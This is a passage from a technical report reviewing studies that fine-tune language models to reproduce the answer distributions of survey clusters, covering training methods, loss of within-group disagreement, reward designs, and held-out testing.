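Small groups remained difficult. After training, the distance was 0.160 for Hindus and 0.159 for Muslims, compared with less than 0.10 for men. Hindus and Muslims each made up under 1% of respondents in one typical wave. Survey estimates are also much less certain for such small groups, and resampling gave distances of 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims.

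More questions would help, but slowly. A quarter of the SubPOP data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take a dataset 25 times larger, or about 80,000 questions, far more than Pew asked in the waves they used. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model might need less data.

### SocSci210: training on individuals

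Kolluri and colleagues trained on individual answers without combining them across participants. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American social science experiments. Each input gives a participant's demographic traits, the material they saw and the question, and the target is their answer. They trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40.

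They measured accuracy on individuals as 100% minus the distance between the predicted and actual answers, as a percentage of the scale's length. A four-point scale is three points long from end to end, so a prediction that misses by one point scores 67%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | Accuracy on individuals | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0.205 |
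| Individual answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Individual answers with generated reasons | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| Preference pairs | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |

Training on individual answers made the distribution more realistic and the individual predictions worse. Both can happen because the accuracy measure gives a higher score to a model that ignores disagreement among members. In the religion example, a model that always answers "rather important" is off by 0.8 points on average, for an accuracy of 73%. A model that gives the four answers in the same proportions as the members, without knowing who gave which, is off by 1.05 points on average, for an accuracy of 65%.

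Training on preference pairs predicted individuals' answers most accurately, but it matched the distribution of answers less well than ordinary training on the answers. Preference training can also narrow the spread of a model's answers. It suits a developer who wants to predict what one person will say, but ordinary training is better for simulating a cluster.

The generated reasons made both measures worse on new experiments. But they improved the distribution measure when the model had trained on other parts of the same experiment, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini's explanations repeated information about that particular question.

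Results look much better when a model is tested on the experiments it was trained on than when it is tested on new ones. Kolluri and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on three quarters of each experiment's conditions, such as different versions of a news story, and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, or to 0.063 with generated reasons. For new questions within the same experiments, it fell from 0.224 to 0.125, or to 0.114 with reasons.

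The result for new conditions is weaker evidence than it seems. The model had already learned how people answered the same question under other conditions, and experimental changes often have small effects. Repeating the earlier answers might have done as well, but Kolluri and colleagues don't report that comparison. They note that 0.063 is lower than the 0.090 they got by resampling real participants. But the dataset has about 480 answers for each combination of condition and question, and resampling that many should move a distribution by less than 0.02. Many of the combinations they tested must therefore have had far fewer answers, which makes 0.090 easy to beat.

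### Learning the differences between groups

A model that reproduces a cluster's answers is of little use to a developer who already has them. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore ask whether a trained model can be more accurate than its training data. This is possible because a sample contains random error, especially in small groups.

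The researchers took 20 questions from each of five surveys, including the ESS and WVS. They trained on samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents and treated the full survey as the truth. Each group consisted of people who gave the same answers to five or six background questions, so many groups were tiny.

The method has two stages. The model first learns each group's answer distribution, much as in SubPOP, and then learns how answers shift when one background answer changes. Suppose that, across many pairs of otherwise similar groups, people in towns rate the government about one point higher than people in the countryside. The method shifts the model's prediction for a large rural group by that amount and uses the result as the target for a small urban group with the same other traits. It calculates a separate shift at each point of the distribution, such as the lowest tenth or the middle,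 so the distribution's shape can change as well as its average.

With Qwen3-4B, the average distance from the full survey was 0.135 for the training sample, 0.121 after SubPOP-style training and 0.106 after both stages. These distances are on a different scale from those for SubPOP. With Llama3-8B, SubPOP-style training gave a distance of 0.139, worse than using the sample alone. Depending on the survey, SubPOP-style training improved on the sample in 48% to 63% of groups, and the two-stage method did so in 94% to 99%. Huang and colleagues estimate that their method needs 53% to 69% less survey data for the same accuracy, though the advantage shrank once the sample was large.

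Their printed formula for the first stage puts the two distributions in the opposite order from SubPOP's:

$$\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

This is also zero when the distributions match, but it isn't equivalent to training on individual answers, and it becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that nobody in the sample chose. That will always happen when ten people answer on a scale from 0 to 10, because at least one of the eleven options goes unchosen. A developer who copies the method should use SubPOP's order or give every unchosen answer a small probability in the target distribution.

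The theory behind the second stage assumes that background traits act independently. If living in a town affects young and old people differently, an average shift will be wrong for both. Huang and colleagues found that the method still worked on real surveys, where traits are often correlated. A more serious gap is that they didn't compare it with ordinary regression, which can also use large groups to improve estimates for small ones.

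Some evidence suggests that regression would do well. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) compared predictors on 83 questions from two American surveys. Conventional machine learning models trained on survey answers made estimates of averages as precise as those from a survey 7% to 12% larger. Language models gave a smaller gain.

Wei and Zhu also show how to use a biased predictor safely. They average its predictions over a large census file, then add its average error among real respondents:

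$$\hat\mu = \bar f_{\text{census}} + \left(\bar Y_{\text{survey}} - \bar f_{\text{survey}}\right).$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{census}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{survey}}$ are the average predictions for the people in the census file and for the survey respondents, and $\bar Y_{\text{survey}}$ is the respondents' average answer. If the predictor is half a point too high on average, the second term subtracts about half a point. This corrects an estimate of what a population thinks, but it does not change the model's answers to a user.

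The two-stage method would need some adapting to work with clusters. Clusters based on ten value scores don't differ in just one trait, so there is no obvious pair from which to learn a shift. A developer could instead divide each cluster by age or education and learn how those traits shift answers across clusters.

### One adapter per cluster or one model for all

Kang and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each cluster, while Suh and colleagues trained one adapter for all groups and included each group's description in the input. A shared adapter has more data to learn from. With 100 clusters and each cluster's answer distributions for 200 questions, it learns from 20,000 examples, while each separate adapter learns from 200. The shared adapter also has to learn the answer format and which opinions are rare everywhere only once.

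Small clusters also give imprecise answer distributions. If the true share is 45%, the typical sampling error is about 2 percentage points in a cluster of 550 people and 7 points in a cluster of 50. A separate adapter for each cluster learns only from that cluster's data, while a shared adapter can also learn from similar clusters. However, sharing may pull an unusual cluster's answers towards everyone else's.

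Researchers who train one model on all clusters must also decide how much weight to give each. SubPOP has the same number of examples for every group, and Llama-2-7B improved by similar amounts on all 22. If each person's answer is a separate example, a cluster of 19,000 people would supply about 35 times as many examples as one of 550. For the model to learn both equally well, researchers would have to sample fewer answers from the large cluster or repeat those from the small one.

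The main argument for separate adapters is that groups can interfere with one another in a shared model. If a shared model ignores the group description, it will learn the average of all the clusters' answers, which may be wrong for every cluster. It can learn each cluster's answers, but only if training teaches it to use the description.

Two direct comparisons favour separate training over a shared model, by different margins. Over nine cultures, Li, Sitaram and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's average score by 8.1% with separate models, and by a little over 4% with one model whose prompt named the culture. *CoCoA* (2026) reports a much smaller difference across ten language settings, where a single adapter achieved about 91% of the reduction in cultural bias that separate adapters did. On a second measure, where 50 means no preference between local and foreign names and objects, the shared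 adapter scored 56.2 and the separate ones 50.3. Interference seems to explain part of that gap. Neither study measured survey answers, so the difference may be larger or smaller for values.

*CuMA* (2026) takes a middle course. It trains several small adapters and calculates from a person's demographic traits how much to use each one. In the notation from earlier in the report, a layer multiplies its input by

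$$W + \sum_i g_i B_i A_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the weight given to adapter $i$, and most of the weights are zero. Groups with similar values can share an adapter, while groups that conflict can use different ones. The same design could take a cluster label or a value profile in place of demographics.

Money, training time and storage are rarely reasons to avoid separate adapters. Li, Sitaram and colleagues paid $6 per model in 2024, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports training times under 15 minutes on a single graphics card. An adapter of the size that Suh and colleagues used for Llama-2-7B has about 4.2 million numbers and takes up roughly 8 megabytes, so a hundred would need less than a tenth of the space of the model. Testing is likely to be the greater burden, since each adapter can fail in a different way.

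*CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines clusters with individual differences, though it personalises writing style and not values. It uses k-means to group users whose past texts are similar and trains one LoRA adapter per cluster. Each user then gets a list of 128 numbers that adjusts the cluster model's word choices. *CARD* trains this list on pairs of texts, one written by the user and one by the cluster model for the same task, so that the model favours the user's version.

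The tests compare the system's headlines, paper titles and tweets with what the users actually wrote. For headlines, the word overlap was 0.146 without personalisation, 0.148 with only the cluster adapter, 0.207 with only the user's numbers and 0.218 with both. The cluster adapter added little to word overlap, but human judges rated its personalisation 70% to 94% higher than that of the unpersonalised model, depending on the task. With only five earlier texts from a user, the full system still scored about 0.216 for headlines.

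Researchers could build similar pairs from surveys by contrasting a respondent's answer with the cluster model's prediction. The model would then learn how a person differs from the cluster, and the cluster's answers would remain the default for people who have answered only a few questions. Survey answers are much shorter than a user's collected writing, however, so each pair would contain less information.

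## How training erases disagreement within a group

Members of a cluster give similar answers, but they still disagree. A model can lose this disagreement in two ways. If researchers average the members' answers before training, the model never learns that they differ. A model trained on every answer may still give the same one almost every time, because of the training method or because developers always take its most likely answer.

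### Averaging before training

The law of total variance divides the variance of people's answers into disagreement within clusters and differences between them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid C)]}_{\text{within clusters}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C])}_{\text{between clusters}},$$

where $Y$ is a person's answer and $C$ is their cluster. Suppose that two clusters of equal size have mean answers of 2 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each. The variance within clusters is 1. Each cluster mean is one point from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between clusters is also 1, and the total is 2. If researchers replace each person's answer with the cluster mean, only the variance between clusters remains. The standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1, a spread ratio of 0.71.

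Although the overall ratio is 0.71, the ratio inside each cluster is now 0, and using more clusters raises only the overall figure. Kang and colleagues lost the disagreement within clusters in this way. They rounded their training answers randomly, but this could restore a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points, however divided a cluster's members were.

Describing people in more detail doesn't solve the problem. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) grouped WVS respondents whose descriptions of about 60 words were identical apart from their exact age. Ziaei estimated that replacing each person's answer with their group's average would give an average spread ratio of 0.31 over six questions, which corresponds to roughly a tenth of the variance.

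### Training on individual answers

Ziaei's main experiments avoided averaging. Each training example combined a survey question with a description of one respondent, such as a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who is traditional, trusts others and is moderately active in his community. The target was that person's own answer. The respondents came from 12 countries. Ziaei trained on 15 questions and tested on six others, about the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating can be justified. (Two of the test questions also helped determine the descriptions.)

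Ziaei compared supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning. The first two used 100,000 answers each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000. The preference pairs followed Kolluri and colleagues, favouring a respondent's own answer over a different one from someone else. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, a formula gives each a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

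The table shows results for 10,000 test answers, using the model's most likely answer each time. Ziaei calculated the Wasserstein distance and the spread ratio separately for each question in each country, then averaged them. The distances are in scale points, so they can't be compared with those for SubPOP. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained to be an assistant.

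| Model | Correct answers | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, preference training on WVS | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, supervised training on WVS | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, preference training on WVS | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
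| Qwen, reward for accuracy | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, reward for popular answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

The most accurate model, Tulu after preference training on the survey, gave answers with half the standard deviation of the human answers, or a quarter of the variance. Its accuracy of 57.9% is less impressive when compared with two simple rules that ignore all disagreement within a country. Always giving each question's most common answer scores 52.6%, and giving the most common answer in each country scores 63.2%, though the second figure relies on knowing the test answers.

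Survey training did move Tulu's typical answers closer to the human ones, which lowered its Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55. But the base model had a distance of 0.52 without any survey training, and the difference between 0.52 and 0.55 is well within the margin of error.

The losses varied widely between countries. The fine-tuned Tulu model had a spread ratio of 0.11 for Nigeria, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.25 for Kenya, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. But it got 60.9% of the Nigerian answers right and only 53.5% of the British ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it represented Nigerians better.

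### Losses before and after survey training

Much of the spread had disappeared before the model saw any survey data. Ziaei tested the base model and three successive stages of Tulu's general training. The last stage used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Stage | Correct answers | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
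| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised training as an assistant | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| General preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference training on WVS (from the general preference stage) | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised training as an assistant halved the overall ratio and created the gap between the two groups of countries, while adding less than one point of accuracy. General preference training slightly increased the spread. Part of the change after supervised training may come from the prompt, because the base model received plain text to complete and the later versions received a chat. The supervised training examples were also assistant replies instead of survey answers, so the training did not require the model to learn how Nigerians or Germans disagree among themselves.

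*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in other models. It compared three base models with their assistant versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models answered in their own words, and another language model matched each reply to one of the survey's options. In all three pairs, the base model's answers were closer to the human distribution, with Wasserstein distances of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the assistant versions. The assistant versions also about doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

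Temperature, the setting that controls how answers are picked from a model's probabilities, can also hide disagreement that the model has learned. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely answer, and at 1 it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. Ziaei's main results use 0, so even a model that had learned a cluster's 45/30/15/10 split perfectly would give the 45% answer every time.

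Ziaei therefore repeated the test at temperatures of up to 1 on the two models that had preference training on the survey. Tulu's spread ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.65. Ziaei didn't measure the probabilities directly, but 3.7% of Tulu's answers changed, which implies that it gave its most likely answer a probability of about 96% on average. That answer was right only 58% of the time, so the disagreement is missing from the probabilities themselves. A temperature above 1 might add variety, but Grief-Albert and colleagues used 1.5 for their assistant models and still got repetitive answers.

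### The question on wife-beating

Answers to the WVS question on wife-beating run from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The fine-tuned Tulu model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o also gave the same answer for everyone. In fact, 79% of respondents answered 1, and the rest gave higher answers, some much higher. The mean answer was 3.44 in Kenya (with a standard deviation of 2.95), 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria.

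Ziaei suggests that the model has learned the socially desirable answer, 1, which preference training reinforces. This may be partly right, since GPT-4o gave the same answer without survey training. But 1 is also the most common answer overall, so a model that always gives the most common answer would give 1 whether or not it was desirable.

The Qwen models are an exception. On this question, Qwen's spread ratio was 1.20 before survey training, 1.32 after supervised training and 1.02 after preference training on the same kind of pairs as Tulu. In every other post-trained model, the average spread ratio was 0.20 to 0.43 higher for the five Western countries than for the other seven. Qwen's gap was at most 0.08 before survey training and after preference training, and supervised training eliminated it.

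So survey training doesn't have to erase disagreement unequally, but Qwen is a poor example to follow, because a spread ratio near 1 is only useful if the answers are also close to people's. Before survey training, Qwen's answers varied about as much as people's did, but most were wrong. It was right for only 18.5% of respondents on wife-beating and 9.9% on homosexuality. After preference training, its Wasserstein distance was still 0.85 for the non-Western countries and 0.54 for the Western ones.

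### The average answer and the most likely one

Ziaei attributes the loss of spread to cross-entropy, the error that supervised training minimises. According to Ziaei, minimising it drives a model towards the average answer of people who share a description, and averages vary less than individual answers. But the average is the optimum for squared error, while the optimum for cross-entropy is the whole answer distribution, as the derivation for training on individual answers showed. A model that reached this optimum would have a spread ratio of 1 when sampled.

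The results on wife-beating don't fit the explanation either. A model that gave average answers would give about 3 for a typical Kenyan, but Tulu gave 1. Elsewhere Ziaei writes that the model moves towards the most common answer for each description, which fits the results much better.

This distinction also matters for the estimate of 0.31, which Ziaei treats as a floor. A model that gives the most common answer can fall below it without discarding any information. Ziaei therefore can't conclude that the model discards information about Nigerians, Ethiopians and Kenyans just because their ratios are below the estimates for their countries. Suppose 60% of people with one description and 90% of people with another answer 1. The averages differ, but the most common answer is 1 for both, so all the spread disappears. The reverse can happen on an evenly divided question. If 55% of one group and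 45% of another say yes, the averages are almost the same but the most common answers are opposites. This may be why the Western countries' ratios were about twice the estimates for a model that gives averages.

Taking only a model's most likely answer is enough to explain a loss of spread in the main results, even if the model has learned the distribution of answers. It can't explain the temperature test, in which the probabilities themselves had narrowed. Preference training is the likely cause of that narrowing.

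### How preference training and popularity rewards favour one answer

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that preference training exaggerates majorities. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the optimal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

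where $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities, $\pi$ gives the trained model's, and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Common choices of $\beta$ lie between 0.01 and 0.1. With 0.1, a majority of 80% to 20%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of $4^{10}$, about a million to one. Ziaei used 0.05, which raises the odds to the twentieth power.

Training amplifies even a small lead in this way. In the earlier religion example, the answers had shares of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. If each member's answer is paired with a different one from another member, the share of pairs that favour "very important" over "rather important" is $0.45 \times 0.30/0.55 \approx 0.245$, and the reverse is $0.30 \times 0.45/0.70 \approx 0.193$. The odds are only 1.27 to 1, but $1.27^{20}$ is more than 100. A model that started with equal probabilities and reached the optimum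 would say "very important" 99% of the time. Ziaei's models made one pass through the data, so they may have stopped well short of the optimum.

Ziaei's reward for popular answers fails for a simpler reason. The reward for an answer is proportional to the share of people in the country who gave it. If the model gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$ and a share $p_k$ of people chose it, the average reward is $\sum_k q_k p_k$. In the religion example, always saying "very important" earns 0.45. Answering in the same proportions as the cluster earns

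$$0.45^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.325.$$

The model therefore gets the highest reward by ignoring the 55% of members outside the largest group. This holds whenever one group is larger than each of the others, because an average of several rewards can't exceed the largest one. Ziaei divided each share by the largest, which changes the two totals to 1 and 0.72 but doesn't change which is higher. After this training, Qwen's spread ratio fell to 0.21, and to 0 on the importance of family. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already noted that a model that maximises reward without any other constraint will express only the majority opinion.

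The reward for accuracy has the same flaw. It gives 1 for matching a particular respondent's answer and penalizes larger misses more. When people with the same description disagree, the most common answer matches most often, and in the religion example it has the highest average reward even with the penalty. Ziaei found that this reward barely changed the model and attributed this to the randomness of human answers. If the training had worked better, it would probably have reduced the spread of the model's answers.

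### Would sampling restore the supervised model?

Ziaei didn't sample from the supervised Qwen model, so its spread ratio of 0.68 describes only its most likely answers. The model may have learned much more disagreement than this ratio shows. The ratio fell by 0.11 with preference training and 0.05 with supervised training, and Ziaei argues from this that preference training did more damage. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the two runs also used different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data.

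Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) provide the best evidence that supervised training can preserve disagreement, in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They trained four small models on individual answers from the WVS and two American surveys, and used the probabilities of all the options instead of only the most likely one. They measured the chance that two random answers from the same demographic group agree, $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0.325 in the religion example. They then divided the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little.

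Before training, three of the four models had median results between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved a model further from the human level. One model rose from 0.99 to 2.22 on an American survey before recovering. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the model's chance of agreement and the human one can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between their answer distributions. Training that brings the KL divergence close to zero must therefore bring the variety of the model's answers close to the human level.

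This result may not carry over to Ziaei's model, because Skobelev and colleagues tested on questions that were in the training data, while Ziaei's test questions were new. A model can learn how divided a country is over divorce and still be far too certain about homosexuality. Sampling the supervised Qwen model at a temperature of 1 would settle this with little compute.

Supervised training also preserves disagreement only if the training data contains it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as those between individual choice and the wishes of the group. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and gradually lost the ability to give the other side's answer when told to. The same happened in a smaller test with Pew questions on which the majorities of two demographic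 groups disagreed. Training a model on one cluster's majority answers may therefore make it worse at giving anyone else's answers.

Dierking and colleagues reversed this loss in one of the models with a little extra training in recognising which answer belongs to which side. The model's ability to answer for either side rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while its default answers mostly stayed the same.

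### Restoring the spread

Ziaei tried three remedies that require no further training. One takes 5% of the answers from the untuned Qwen model and the rest from the fine-tuned Tulu model. The other two change the prompt for GPT-4o. In one, GPT-4o answers as a random person who fits the description. In the other, it outputs the whole answer distribution, and a program draws an answer from it.

| Remedy | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance | Correct answers |
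|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 5% from untuned Qwen | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 58.3% → 57.0% |
| Answering as a random person | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.63 | 51.2% → 45.2% |
| Stating the distribution | 0.61 → 1.34 | 0.63 → 0.57 | 51.2% → 39.5% |

Mixing Qwen's answers with Tulu's raised Nigeria's spread ratio from 0.13 to 0.36 on Ziaei's held-out test data. Much of that increase could be noise. If 95% of a model's answers on wife-beating are 1 and the other 5% are 5, their standard deviation is 0.87, or 44% of the standard deviation of Nigerians' answers, even if the model has learned nothing about Nigerians. On the data used to choose the mixture, taking half the answers from Qwen gave an almost perfect spread ratio of 0.98, but a worse Wasserstein distance than using Tulu alone.

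Stating the distribution was more promising, raising GPT-4o's ratio on wife-beating from 0 to 1.02. But it exaggerated disagreement on questions where people nearly agree, such as the importance of family, where the ratio was 2.02. The large fall in accuracy is partly unavoidable, because a model that answers in realistic proportions matches individuals less often than one that always gives the most common answer.

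Assistant models seem good at stating distributions. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, two of the three assistant versions stated the distribution more accurately than their base models, and the third was about as accurate as its base model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a distance of 0.27, compared with 0.58 for giving every option the same share. To simulate a survey, developers can therefore ask an assistant model for the distribution, or use a base model if they need individual written replies. Neither test included a model fine-tuned on a survey.

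A program should do the sampling, because models often can't sample from a distribution even when they state it correctly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. The best method that didn't involve training removed only 19% of the error on their main test.

Reinforcement learning can correct this if the reward depends on how often the model already gives an answer. Arabi and colleagues, as well as Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, use versions of

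$$r_k = p_k - q_k,$$

the target share minus the model's current share. If a model says "very important" 96% of the time, that answer earns $0.45 - 0.96 = -0.51$, while a rare "rather important" earns almost 0.30. When the shares match, every reward is zero and the model has no reason to favour the top answer. With this reward, Arabi and colleagues cut the coin's probability of heads from 68% to 4%, and they report improvements on stated opinion distributions too.

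Kulkarni and colleagues tested several such rewards on maths and programming problems, with a target mix of languages for the solutions. The models came close to an even mix, but were 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. Models usually matched the target better when the reward used the ratio of the two shares rather than the difference, because the ratio corrects rare answers more strongly. If the target for "rather important" is 30% and the model gives it 1% of the time, the difference is 0.29, but $p_k/q_k - 1$ is 29.

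None of these rewards can restore an answer that the model never gives. With eight samples per question, as in Ziaei's experiments, a model that gives its top answer 96% of the time will give that answer all eight times in 72% of cases, leaving no different answers for training to compare. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore began with supervised training that made the model give every option reasonably often. A developer could do the same for a cluster, using its members' individual answers.

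Developers can also change preference training. Slocum and colleagues split its penalty into two parts, so that developers can control the variety of answers separately from the distance to the starting model. In principle, the right setting makes the model's answers match people's preferences, apart from the influence of the starting model. For chat, they found that a compromise between variety and quality worked best. The choice of pairs also affects the shares of each answer. With pairs of cluster members like those above and equal starting probabilities, the setting meant to give proportional answers would produce shares of about 33%, 26%, 21% and 20% instead of the correct 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. Drawing the rejected answer at random from the other options on the questionnaire would give the correct shares.

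## Testing the model on survey answers it has not seen

A model trained on a cluster's answers should also predict answers that weren't in its training data, such as the cluster's views on a question from another survey. To test this, the developer has to decide what to hold out, what to compare the model with, how to measure its errors and how to read its answers.

### What to hold out

| Held out | What a good result shows |
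|---|---|
| Respondents | The model describes the cluster, not just the members in the training data |
| Questions | It can predict the cluster's answers to something new |
| Whole topics | It doesn't depend on similar questions in the training data |
| Clusters | It can represent a group from its description alone |
| Countries | What it learned applies in other places |
| A whole survey | It doesn't depend on one survey's wording, sample or year |

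The test is easy if only respondents are held out, not questions. If 45% of a cluster's members in the training data call religion very important, about 45% of its other members will too, and a table of the training answers would predict that as well as any model. Holding out questions makes the test harder, as long as they aren't too similar to the training questions. WVS interviewers ask about confidence in a series of institutions, so a random split could put confidence in churches in the training data and confidence in the government in the test. Holding out whole topics prevents this.

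The developer should set the test respondents aside before computing the clusters, because otherwise their answers influence where the cluster centres fall. Each test respondent is then assigned to the nearest cluster using only the clustering questions, and their answers to the test questions become the target. In small clusters, this target is imprecise because there are few test respondents. A fifth of a cluster of 550 is 110 people, and a share of 45% among them has a typical sampling error of nearly 5 percentage points. Repeating the whole procedure five times, with a different fifth held out each time, allows the developer to test on every respondent.

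### Circular tests

A test is circular if the model has to predict the same answers that defined the groups. Suppose people's scores on one question are random and follow a bell curve, and k-means uses those scores to split the people into two clusters. The clusters will explain 64% of the variance in the scores because the algorithm put the high scores in one cluster and the low scores in the other, but they will explain nothing about any other question. A model that learned the two cluster means would pass a test on the first question without learning anything about people's values.

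In Ziaei's WVS study, the respondent descriptions given to the model revealed something about the answers to two of the six test questions, whether men make better political leaders and whether homosexuality is justifiable. Each description placed the respondent at one of three levels on each of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, traditional–secular and survival–self-expression. The WVS computes an index for each dimension from twelve answers, and the answers to both questions are among the twelve used for the self-expression index.

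To measure the effect, Ziaei used only the human answers and tested how much better one can predict a person's answer from their country and self-expression level than from their country alone. Adding the level raised the share of correct predictions by 7.0 percentage points for the question on political leaders and 1.7 for the one on homosexuality. The increase was 0.1 points for the question on wife-beating, which isn't part of the index.

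Ziaei then scored the models on the other four questions alone and concluded that their ordering was unchanged. The figures only partly support this. GPT-4o's spread ratio had been higher than the trained Tulu's (0.58 against 0.50), but on these four questions it was slightly lower (0.41 against 0.43). Tulu's accuracy gain from survey training also fell, from 8.2 points to 5.5. Some of these changes may come from differences between the questions rather than from the overlap.

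The simplest remedy is to drop the overlapping test questions. A developer who wants to keep those questions can recompute the descriptions without them, which Ziaei didn't do. The training questions need the same check. Two of Ziaei's training questions, on the importance of religion and on divorce, also belong to the indices, so the model could learn to take those answers directly from the description, which wouldn't help it with most new questions.

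With ESS data, developers can avoid most of the problem by clustering on the PVQ items and testing on the rest of the questionnaire. With WVS data, they have to divide the questions into separate sets for clustering, training and testing. Ziaei's calculation on human answers is worth repeating for every test question. If knowing someone's cluster makes their answer much easier to predict, that suggests the question overlaps with those used for clustering. If it doesn't help at all, the clusters don't differ on that question, so it can't be used to test whether a model represents them.

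### Published results in the training data

The WVS and Pew publish their results, so a model's original training text may include the answers to a test question. None of the studies in this section measures how much this affects the results. Grief-Albert and colleagues also note that their Pew survey dates from 2019, while their models were trained on text written as late as 2024 or 2025. Opinions may have changed in between, so the test could count an up-to-date answer as an error.

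The best protection is to use a survey whose fieldwork ended after the model's training data did. For many current models, the twelfth ESS round would qualify. Clusters also offer some protection, because nobody has published the answer distribution of a cluster that a researcher has just computed. However, national results for well-known questions appear in many articles, and these would help a model trained on them guess the cluster's distribution.

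### Baselines and a ceiling

An error of 0.12 means little without a baseline to compare it with. Each baseline in the table rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Baseline | What the model shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| The same probability for every option | It knows something about the answers |
| The whole population's answer distribution, used for every cluster | It knows how the clusters differ |
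| The most common answer | Its accuracy doesn't come only from siding with majorities |
| A simple statistical model trained on the same survey | The task benefits from a language model |
| The original model with the best available prompt | The training was worth doing |

This baseline uses the population's answers to the new question, which the model doesn't have, so it is a reference point rather than a fair comparison. It is still the most informative baseline for work with clusters, because a model can score well on every cluster by describing people in general. Kang and colleagues left it out, and their model might not have beaten it.

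The ceiling comes from people, as with the resampled respondents in the SubPOP results. A simple way to estimate it is to divide a cluster's respondents at random into two halves and measure the distance between their answer distributions. A baseline and a ceiling together give the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

$$\frac{d_{\text{baseline}} - d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{baseline}} - d_{\text{human}}}.$$

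If the population's answers differ from a cluster's by 0.18, the model's differ from the cluster's by 0.12, and the two halves of the cluster differ from each other by 0.03, the model has closed 0.06 of a possible 0.15, or 40% of the gap.

### New countries and new questions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test on held-out countries and questions in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven models with 7 to 32 billion weights on answer distributions from 46 countries in the seventh WVS wave, using the KL divergence as Suh and colleagues did for SubPOP. They held out eight African countries and a second group of eleven middle-income countries. They also split the questions by topic, training on subjects such as social values, trust and migration, and testing on politics.

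The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. For the "wrong country" column, the researchers asked the trained model about a randomly chosen country and compared its answer with the original country's data.

| Test | Untrained | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
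|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
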